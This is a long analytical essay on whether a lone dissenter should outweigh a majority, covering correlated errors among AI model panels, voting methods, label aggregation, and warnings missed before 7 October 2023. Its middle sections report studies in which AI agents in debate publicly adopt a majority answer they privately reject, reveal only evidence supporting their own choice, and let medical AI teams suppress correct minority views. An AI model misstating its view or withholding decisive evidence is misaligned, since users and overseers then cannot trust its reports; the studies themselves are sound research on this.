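Under Condorcet's assumptions, a lone dissenter deserves almost no attention. If ten analysts are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by nine. When nine say no and one says yes, the dissenter's vote cancels one of the others, leaving eight. The odds in favour of the majority are then 9 to the power of 8, or about 43 million to one, before accounting for the base rate. The argument for listening to a lone dissenter therefore depends on Condorcet's assumptions being false.

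Analysts' judgments are often correlated. If nine of ten analysts all read the same file and drew the same conclusion from it, they contribute one judgment between them, and the real split is one against one. Most groups lie somewhere between that and full independence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much a group's average accuracy varies from question to question. It implies that N voters are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten analysts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above two.

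AI systems can be even less independent than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models that graded other models' answers, and found that they supplied only about 2.2 independent votes. No way of weighting the nine could recover a third independent vote. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions about share prices, and their errors were so similar that they counted as only 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 64.9 per cent for independent voters of the same accuracy. A service that asked several AI models for a view on the border might therefore add several votes to the majority but hardly any evidence.

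### When there is too little disagreement

Even a group that meets Condorcet's conditions will often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a user would see a split, defined as at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the advisers split on about 61 per cent of questions. They are unanimous on only 12 per cent, and there is a lone dissenter on the remaining 27 per cent.

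Disagreement is therefore normal in a healthy group, and a shortage of it, which Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit", can be a bad sign. They simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. Independent advisers would split on 95 per cent of questions, but advisers with strongly correlated errors split on only 63 per cent. The correlation also raised the chance that all fourteen would be wrong from one in twenty million to one in 66. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell whether a unanimous group is right.

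To check whether its analysts disagree too rarely, a service would record each analyst's answer before combining the answers, estimate the analysts' accuracy from questions that have since been settled, and calculate how often independent analysts of that accuracy would split. If the real analysts split less often, they may be sharing sources or assumptions.

There may also be innocent explanations. People agree more on easy questions, and a group with one weak member can often have a lone dissenter but few splits. Sasahara and colleagues construct a case in which advisers with correlated errors split more often than independent ones. They leave tests on real panels to future work.

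Rare events make the comparison harder still. Suppose ten analysts answer yes or no each week to whether an attack is coming, and each is right in 98 per cent of weeks. If their errors were independent, they would split with at least two on each side only about once in sixty weeks, so a service could wait years before it noticed that such splits were missing. A shortage of splits also describes a group's habits over many questions, so it cannot show whether a lone dissenter is right this week. Sasahara and colleagues advise that if a minority answer points to a potentially serious risk, the system should keep that warning visible even when it presents a single combined answer.

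### Training software to overrule a majority

Software might do better if it could examine how people reached their answers as well as the answers themselves. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, tried this with AI agents. They gave three language models 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks, covering subjects such as school science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They told each one to play a different character: a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst or an intuitive challenger. The agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers and debated for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed their minds and why.

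At the end, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions, or 39 per cent. The minority was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent). Majority voting got 74.3 per cent of all the questions right. A perfect judge that sided with the minority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised that to 84.3 per cent.

He and colleagues attribute the correct minorities to errors that the models share because they learned from similar text. The 25.5 per cent figure does not establish this, because three independent voters who were each right 74.5 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions would also produce a correct minority in 25.5 per cent of their two-to-one splits. Better evidence of shared error is that no agent ended up with the right answer on about 276 questions, or 16 per cent of the total, so even the perfect judge would miss them. Three independent voters of that accuracy would all be wrong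 on less than 2 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Some of the 276 were probably just hard. They still outnumber the 175 cases in which a dissenter had the right answer, so most of the majority's errors had no dissenter with the right answer.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones, to predict when the minority was right. It used 22 features of each debate. Ten described how the agents had argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and whether it brought in new arguments. Four described the pattern of votes. For the other eight, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated the reasoning without having the right answers. The classifier overturned the majority only when its estimate of the chance that the minority was right exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each benchmark.

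The table compares this classifier with other ways of handling the 686 splits. The last column gives the change in accuracy over all 1,754 questions.

| Method | Majorities rightly overturned | Majorities wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
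| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier was right in 81.2 per cent of the cases where it overturned a majority, but it achieved this by rarely overturning one. It chose the minority's answer in only 39 of the 175 cases where the minority was right, or 22.3 per cent. GPT-4o did so in nearly twice as many cases but still made the results worse, because it overturned even more majorities that had been right. He and colleagues blame this on blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. All the models in the experiment are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so a current judge might do better.

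The most useful features measured how much the other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning during the debate. The program did best on mathematics, because one agent can point to an exact mistake in another's working. All 11 of its reversals there were right, compared with three of five on common-sense questions. The overall gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each benchmark's threshold using the same questions they used to report results. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell from 1.7 points to 1.1.

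The experiment used AI agents answering benchmark questions, not analysts judging rare events. Every agent saw the same question, and none had a private source. The classifier also learned from 686 splits with known answers, including 175 in which the minority was right, and no intelligence service has records of 175 surprise attacks that a lone analyst foresaw. The experiment shows that a record of an argument can contain clues about who is right, but not how often a lone analyst's warning is right or whether the same clues would work on intelligence reports.

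The scoring also doesn't suit a warning system, because He and colleagues count one wrong reversal as cancelling one right one. With the 4 per cent alert threshold from the ten-analyst example, a service whose dissenters were right a quarter of the time should act on every dissent, and a cautious classifier that missed 136 of 175 right minorities would serve it badly. For rare events, dissenters would probably be right much less often than that. The decision depends on whether they are right more than 4 per cent of the time, which benchmark questions cannot settle.

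In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three freely available AI models 150 competition mathematics questions. For each question, they took a majority vote over 16 answers from one model. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 per cent of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing between existing answers could not have corrected most of the errors.

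Ma and Zhang then gathered eight more responses in various ways, and changed the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs to compute the answer, and changing the vote only when at least six of the eight agreed, corrected 2.6 errors per hundred cases and introduced none. Consulting a more accurate model helped too, but no more than using that model alone would have. Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement. Still, the result fits the case of the ten analysts, where a phone call about the source could add much more than another opinion on the same file.

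### Asking people what others will say

Another approach needs no record of the argument and no training cases. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

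Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Many people say east because most of Nevada lies east of most of California, but Reno is about 86 miles further west than Los Angeles. Suppose that 70 per cent of people say east and expect 90 per cent of others to agree. The other 30 per cent know that the answer is west and that few people realise this, so they expect only 15 per cent to agree. The average prediction for "west" is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15, or 11.5 per cent. The actual share is higher, at 30 per cent, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it, although the majority said east.

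The method works because people who hold uncommon knowledge usually know that it is uncommon. Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say "Philadelphia" in a world where it was the capital, and 60 per cent say it in the real world, where some have heard of Harrisburg. People don't know which world they are in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say "Philadelphia". The actual share is lower than they predict, which shows that "Philadelphia" is wrong even though most people choose it.

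Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, since people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that no formula using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers, so any such formula must get at least one wrong. A service that records only the tenth analyst's 40 per cent and low confidence has the same problem.

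In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48 per cent fewer errors, and made 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

The artworks are the closest of these to a warning problem, because expensive works, like attacks, are rare. An average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional had sensibly allowed for most works being cheap, and the vote then counted that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25 per cent of the votes, instead of 50, to call a work expensive.

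All these questions already had answers when people considered them, and the method has done less well on future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects an earlier claim that the method had beaten every alternative over a season of American football. After a coding error was fixed, the method had picked the winner in 170 of 256 games instead of 174, slightly fewer than media experts' most common picks got right. A small difference can be enough to produce a wrong pick. In one game, the method chose the Cleveland Browns, who lost, because 22 per cent of participants had picked them and people had expected only 20 per cent to do so.

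Rutchick and colleagues ran three further tests after publicly committing to an analysis plan. The table gives the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Group and events | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, 216 football games | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| Top scorers on a football quiz, same games | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| All participants, 110 US election races | 79.1 | 80.0 |
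| Top scorers on a politics quiz, same races | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Self-described experts, same races | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| Basketball enthusiasts, 465 games | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The method improved the forecasts of people who had demonstrated their knowledge, but only by a few games or races in each test. It did worse than the majority among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three tests. Uncommon knowledge may be scarcer for future events, since nobody can know who will win a game on Sunday the way someone can know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

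The method is also unlikely to pick out correct minority answers from AI models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted it to panels of models by calculating each model's predictions from how often the models' answers had matched in the past. They proved that, under their assumptions, it gives the right answer no larger an advantage on average than a majority vote does. They argue that this is because the method relies on people's tendency to underestimate how many others will give the right answer, which is much weaker in AI models.

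To use the method with the ten analysts, the service would first need to change its question. All ten would answer no to "Will there be an attack this week?", as they would in a majority vote, so there would be no minority to find. Suppose the service instead asks whether anything has happened to make an attack much more likely than usual. The tenth analyst says yes and expects to be the only one. The other nine say no and expect nobody to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 1 per cent and the actual share is 10 per cent, so the method picks "yes".

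The method would also pick "yes" if the tenth analyst had misread the report or tended to see threats everywhere. In a group of ten, one vote is worth 10 percentage points, so almost any dissent that colleagues don't expect will be surprisingly popular. The method's best theoretical results are for large crowds, where many people hold the uncommon knowledge and a single mistaken voter hardly changes the total. In a small team, the gap between prediction and vote may mean that one analyst knows something the others don't, but the service still has to ask that analyst what it is.

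## What weakens a dissent before it is counted?

Pooling formulas and voting methods can only use a dissent that somebody has recorded. Even the classifier in *Minority Sentinel* could rescue only the minority answers that AI agents were still giving when their debate ended. Before a dissent is counted, a triage tool that has learned from past majorities may rank it low, a summary may leave it out, or the dissenter may state the majority's view while privately disagreeing.

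Most of the evidence on these losses comes from software that processed people's labels and opinions, or from teams of AI agents. Fewer experiments have tested people under pressure. The main ones here are Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s and a recent comparison of West Point cadets with the public.

### Learning from the majority's labels

Software learns to rank reports by training on past examples, each labelled with the supposedly right answer. When several people label the same example and disagree, developers usually keep the majority's label and discard the others. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes the effect on software that detects sexist comments. A comment that two out of three people call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist, and a model that agrees with the third person is marked wrong. Training therefore teaches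 the model to predict the majority's label.

The choice of label can affect what a model learns more than the evidence does. In the earlier example of a thousand weeks, a unit cancelled leave in 114 of them and an attack followed in 16. Suppose ten analysts judged each of the 114 reports of cancelled leave, and each time nine called it routine and one called it urgent. A model trained on the majority's labels would learn that cancelled leave is always routine. A model trained on the share of analysts who called each report urgent would learn a figure of 10 per cent, and one trained on whether an attack followed would learn 14 per cent.

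An agency might also train a tool on its records of which reports officers closed. A report that an officer closed without checking would then train the tool to treat similar reports as needing no check. This is an inference about intelligence triage tools, since the published experiments mostly concern online comments.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports an experiment with 20,148 online posts. Three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half. The researchers trained a small language model on the majority labels and tested it on 1,892 other posts. It matched the majority label on 80 per cent of the posts that people had agreed about. On the disputed posts, it matched the majority label only 58 per cent of the time and a minority label 29 per cent of the time.

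The model's confidence scores also gave little sign of when it was unreliable. On posts where people had disagreed over whether to label them "hateful" or "offensive", its average confidence in its wrong answers was 71 per cent. A triage tool with the same fault would give a disputed report an unreliable score that looked like any other.

The people who labelled the posts also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who labelled these borderline posts differently, 58 per cent had more than half of their highlighted words in common. They had apparently noticed the same thing but set different thresholds, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disputes. Analysts who read the same report can differ in the same way.

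Keeping the minority labels in the training data, the natural remedy, has had mixed results. Muhumuza and colleagues tried soft labels, which record a two-to-one split as two-thirds and one-third, and accuracy on disputed posts stayed at 58 per cent. They also trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 people. It was less accurate on disputed posts, at 55 per cent, although its confidence in its errors on the borderline posts fell to 50 per cent. Averaging the 106 outputs into a final answer may have suppressed the minority view again. The researchers suggest using the model's lower confidence as a signal to send disputed posts to a person.

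Bazaid and Zubiaga give a reason to doubt that such a signal would be dependable. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers label each one. Soft labels brought a model's predictions closer to people's judgments on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each person reliably identified which comments people would dispute. A service that wants to know which reports divide its analysts should therefore keep their actual labels, because a model may not be able to reconstruct the disagreement later.

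*Beyond Majority Voting: Agreement-Based Clustering to Model Annotator Perspectives in Subjective NLP Tasks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method groups like-minded people, models each group's labels, and combines the groups only in the final prediction. This worked better than using majority labels or modeling each person separately. But it might not help a lone analyst, whose occasional dissents provide few examples for modeling a separate point of view.

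In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why people who label data disagree. They may misunderstand the task, read an ambiguous rule differently, or hold different values. Each calls for a different response, but a majority vote treats them all alike. The tenth analyst in the running example disagrees for a fourth reason, having read a report that the others have not. A majority label discards that reason too, even though in this case it is the one most likely to bear on whether an attack is coming.

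*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that the field commonly treats disagreement as noise. Some projects choose labellers partly for how rarely they disagree with others. Some use statistical cleaning that deletes outliers, even though experts may regard these as the most important examples. Much of this literature concerns offensive language, where there may be no single right answer. Warnings are different because events eventually show whether an attack came. A service could therefore train its software on outcomes instead of opinions, though attacks are rare.

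Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from labeling data to checking labels suggested by a machine. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it. If an analyst confirms a tool's "routine" label for this reason, and the agency trains the tool on that confirmation, the agency is using the tool's own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

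### What a summary leaves out

A report that survives triage may still disappear when software condenses it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by collecting 3,000 written opinions from the public on ten questions about policy and technology and having 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, among other things. The researchers trained a scoring program on most of those ratings and used it to compare the models.

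To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented self-declared minority views less well than other views, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also represented opinions that software identified as unusual in content less well, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by no more than 0.002, so group size did not cause the gaps.

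The gap of 0.08 is larger than the full range of the 18 models' average overall scores, which ran from 0.55 to 0.62. But it is an average, so it doesn't show how often a summary left out an opinion altogether. The scoring program's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48, though the correlation for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20.

Fewer than one in ten of the people who held either kind of minority opinion held both. The self-declared minority often wrote hesitantly, which the researchers suggest makes their views easier to overlook. The other group made unusual points, such as a link between tariffs and conversations about race, without realising they were unusual. The tenth analyst's report gives an unusual reason for concern and marks it low confidence, so a summariser with the same tendencies could underrepresent it for both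 reasons.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) propose combining the opinions before any model writes the summary. They tried this on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A language model first turns each review into a list of judgments, such as "plot, positive" and "pacing, negative". They then use a formula to search for the set of judgments that disagrees least with the reviews as a whole. A language model puts the result into sentences only after this step has determined which views survive.

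When the researchers instead asked models to reconcile the reviews while writing, some, including GPT-5, did it well and others badly. Combining the judgments before writing gave consistently strong results across models. In an intelligence service, it would also let an auditor inspect the combined judgments before they were turned into prose.

The formula would not necessarily preserve a lone warning. Suppose nine analysts judge "attack likely" to be false and one judges it to be true. If the formula minimises total disagreement, it picks "false", as a majority vote would, because "false" conflicts with one analyst and "true" with nine. If it instead minimises the largest disagreement with any one analyst, the two answers tie, and averaging them gives "mixed". That result reflects the warning, but it would be the same if the analysts were split five to five. A service could avoid both problems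 by giving the writing model the split, along with the dissenter's number, confidence and reason.

### AI teams that write up their own disagreements

In some systems, AI agents debate a question and another AI agent combines their views into an answer. Developers have built medical teams of this kind, made up entirely of AI agents playing different specialists. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, created a program called MedAgentAudit to look for ten types of failure in such teams. They applied it to 14,400 cases, covering six team designs and six sets of medical questions.

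In 5.11 per cent of cases, a correct minority view appeared but the team of agents kept the majority's wrong answer. In one example, an agent in the radiology role saw enlarged ventricles in a scan, but the final answer followed two other agents who had read them as normal.

The 5.11 per cent is a share of all cases, including the many in which no correct minority view can have appeared, so it understates the danger to a correct dissenter. If such a view had appeared in one case in ten, the teams would have suppressed it in about half of those cases. The rate rose from about 4 per cent when the teams first combined their views to between 17 and 19 per cent in the second and third rounds. Cases that need more rounds are probably harder or more disputed, so the rise doesn't prove that longer discussion causes suppression.

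Authority bias was much more common, at 28.76 per cent of cases. Zhu and colleagues recorded it when a team accepted an answer because of the speaker's role, without checking it against the patient's record or scan. It appeared in 35 per cent of first attempts to combine views and 69 per cent of third attempts. Authority bias can work for or against a minority. In one case, the agent that combined the views followed a single agent labelled "Radiology", although two specialists kept to a different answer. A junior analyst with better evidence might still be overruled in such a system.

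The agents rarely tested each other's evidence in their discussions. In 98 per cent of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the source material. In one case, three agents chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. An analyst's objection could be lost in the same way if a summariser treated it as a matter of wording.

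These percentages are approximate because the auditor was an AI program. Medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts, half of which reported a failure. They rejected 48 of those 200 reports and found only six missed failures among the other 200.

### How much silence can a group survive?

Software cannot weigh a dissent that nobody states. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when discussion can correct a wrong majority. In the model, a group chooses between a right answer and a wrong one over several rounds. Each member has a private answer, but the others see only what that member states publicly.

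Members who privately disagree with the majority around them may state the majority's answer anyway, with a probability *c*, the withholding rate. Those who withhold may then come to believe what they said, with a probability *a*, which Mansuri and colleagues call the internalisation rate. Members who state their own answer may reconsider when they see others disagree. The net correction rate, *γ* (gamma), measures how much more often open disagreement moves someone from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

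Suppose a member whom everyone else contradicts reconsiders with probability *ρ* (rho), and a member who reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability *r*. Then gamma (*γ*) is *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*), or *ρ*(2*r* − 1). It is positive only if people who reconsider end up right more than half the time.

The model's main result concerns a group in which almost everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the few who are right lose a share *ca* of their number because some withhold and then change their minds. They gain a share (1 − *c*)*γ* because the rest speak up. Their number grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

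*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the model with *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8. Gamma is then 0.6, and the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 per cent. Suppose that 100 members of a very large group have the right answer and 40 per cent of them withhold it. Of the 40 who stay silent, 20 adopt the wrong answer. Of the 60 who speak, 12 are talked out of the right answer, but the 60 win over 48 others. The number with the right answer rises to 116, and the right answer spreads. If 70 per cent withhold it instead, 35 of the silent members adopt the wrong answer. Of the 30 who speak, six are talked out of the right answer, and the 30 win over only 24 others. The number with the right answer falls to 83, and the right answer dies out.

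The critical rate varies a lot with the other numbers. If everyone who states the majority's answer comes to believe it (*a* = 1), the rate falls to 37.5 per cent. If people who stay silent never change their private view, it rises to 100 per cent, because they can still speak up later. If *a* stays at 0.5 but reconsidering leads to the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, the rate falls to 29 per cent. If reconsidering is no more accurate than a coin toss, the group cannot recover at all, no matter how honest its members are.

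The formula fits a team of ten analysts only loosely. It describes averages in a large group, whereas the outcome in a team with one dissenter depends on whether that person speaks. It also assumes two rival answers, and the tenth analyst's estimate of 40 per cent does not fit neatly into either. Still, it suggests that encouraging people to speak will achieve little if their colleagues don't reconsider when they hear a dissent.

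Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on teams of AI agents built from nine language models. In the main test, five agents chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing contained three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, but each agent also held private notes that reversed the balance when combined. Only some agents had enough notes to find the right answer alone. Over three rounds, each agent stated a choice and could reveal one note per round. The researchers asked separately for an answer that no other agent would see.

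They also varied the instructions. One version told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, another gave no guidance, and a third told them to value cohesion. Agents withheld more often as the pressure to conform increased. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion over a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on two outside benchmarks, HiddenBench and a medical test called MedEInst, but was unclear on a third, MuSiQue.

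A follow-up experiment tested cause and effect in four of the models. When the researchers replaced every agent's statement with the majority's answer, discussion brought almost no gain. Replacing every public statement with the agent's private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than others, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily in private as well. They also tended to reveal only the notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, although a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. For all six models tested both ways, teams gained more with reasoning off or at its lowest level.

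Agents also withheld more often when their evidence looked weaker. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on MedEInst, where the crucial clue looked weak beside the shared description of the case. The tenth analyst's single unchecked source resembles the MedEInst clue. If people behave the same way, the analysts whose evidence most needs a second look will withhold most often.

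Some of the agents counted as withholding had probably been persuaded, because the count included every agent that moved to the majority's public answer, even if its private answer had moved too. The model also predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority. The extra recoveries happened when private evidence reached the rest of the team, which the equations leave out. An analyst with a new source may therefore do more good by sharing what the source said than by repeating the estimate.

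### Agents that give in but keep the premise

An agent that joins the majority may still have the information behind its old answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for that information inside four AI models. They used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model must first work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answered alone. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

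As the model began its second answer, the researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into words it was close to producing. They checked whether the unspoken middle step was among the top 100 words or word fragments more often than an unrelated name of the same kind. They then repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it. The table's last two columns give the difference in percentage points for agents that gave in.

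| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of middle step, visible | Trace of middle step, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 | 25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still showed a clear trace of the original middle step while stating the majority's answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened that trace in the two Qwen models, the original answer came back in up to 41 per cent of tests on the smaller model and 19 per cent on the larger, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they used an unrelated name. Strengthening the trace had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

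A model may carry a trace of "Spain" without believing the answer is Madrid, or lack the trace without having been persuaded. When copies of a model debated freely, counting the answers favoured by their internal activity was usually no more accurate than counting their stated answers. The result is better read as a warning that agreement at the end of an AI debate can overstate how far the agents' information has converged.

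The first two columns show that three of the four models gave in more often when they couldn't see their own first answer, and the difference was very large for the smallest Qwen model. The fourth model, Llama, gave in less often when it couldn't see its first answer. A service that runs AI agents in debate should therefore store each agent's first answer and test whether showing it to the agent helps that model hold its position.

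### People under similar pressures

Ni and Zou modelled their scripted agents on the actors in Asch's experiments. Asch, a psychologist, asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. All but one person in each group were actors, who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 real participants went along with them in about 37 per cent of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter never went along.

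Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. These reactions roughly match internalising and withholding in the model by Mansuri and colleagues. In another version of the experiment, one of Asch's actors gave the right answer, and participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. An analyst with one visible ally may therefore find it much easier to keep dissenting, although strangers comparing lines have less at stake than colleagues assessing a threat.

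Human groups also struggle with tasks like the job-candidate one. Mansuri and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups relied on information that every member had and looked for evidence to confirm their first preferences. Dissent could help such groups recover. The AI experiments reproduce a known human problem, but their withholding rates and critical rates apply only to the AI agents tested.

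Pressure can also come from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. All were about the same age and had attended university. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

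In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. After allowing for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test that. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

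Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of failing to follow correct AI advice, which cadets did in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Some may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been sure of their first answer. Either way, an alert may not change an officer's mind, even when the software has correctly passed a dissent upward.

The cadets also considered how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. Paying attention to reliability is sensible, but it could weaken a warning marked "low confidence" if readers take the label as a reason to ignore the report instead of checking it.

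In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues measured what people did when a machine gave them wrong advice, but not whether people fail to act because a machine has given no alert. The second kind of automation bias matters most for a lost warning.

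## Why did warnings fail to reach decision-makers before 7 October 2023?

On the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza, compared it with the signs they expected before a raid, and decided that no raid was coming. At about half past six the next morning, Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, and its allies attacked southern Israel. They killed around 1,200 people, according to Israeli tallies that Connor (2025) cites in *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*.

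Warnings about Gaza had to pass up through a military hierarchy. The Gaza Division guards the border and answers to Southern Command, which answers to the General Staff under the chief of staff, then Herzi Halevi. The division and the command each have their own intelligence officer. These officers rely on Military Intelligence, whose Unit 8200 intercepts communications, and on the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. In the months before October, several junior people warned of an attack, but most of their warnings went no higher than the division.

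### A plan that few officers believed

Israeli intelligence found an early version of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. The army called it "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas wanted to build, not something it was about to do. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers, far fewer than the plan called for. Some officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. Halevi says he learned of the plan only in late October 2023.

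At least one general took Jericho Wall seriously. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on it, Ynetnews reported. He reasoned that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if there was confusion about why its forces were on alert. Nobody acted on the order, and by October 2023 Finkelman was in charge of Southern Command.

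The most persistent warnings came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., who studied Hamas's training. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell's 2024 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research body, describes her reports. In July 2023, several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were drilling twice a week, apparently to practise seizing Israeli farming communities near the border. V. concluded that they were preparing for a real attack, and several colleagues agreed. Lawfare reports three written warnings over six months.

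V. emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others, arguing that Hamas was actively rehearsing Jericho Wall and already had forces that could carry it out when the order came. The officer called the scenario "imaginary" and the exercises "showmanship", according to *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, an investigation by Ilnai (2024) for the newspaper Israel Hayom. *The Jerusalem Post* reported in October 2026 that Israel's High Court had allowed the press to identify the officer as Lieutenant Colonel Amidror.

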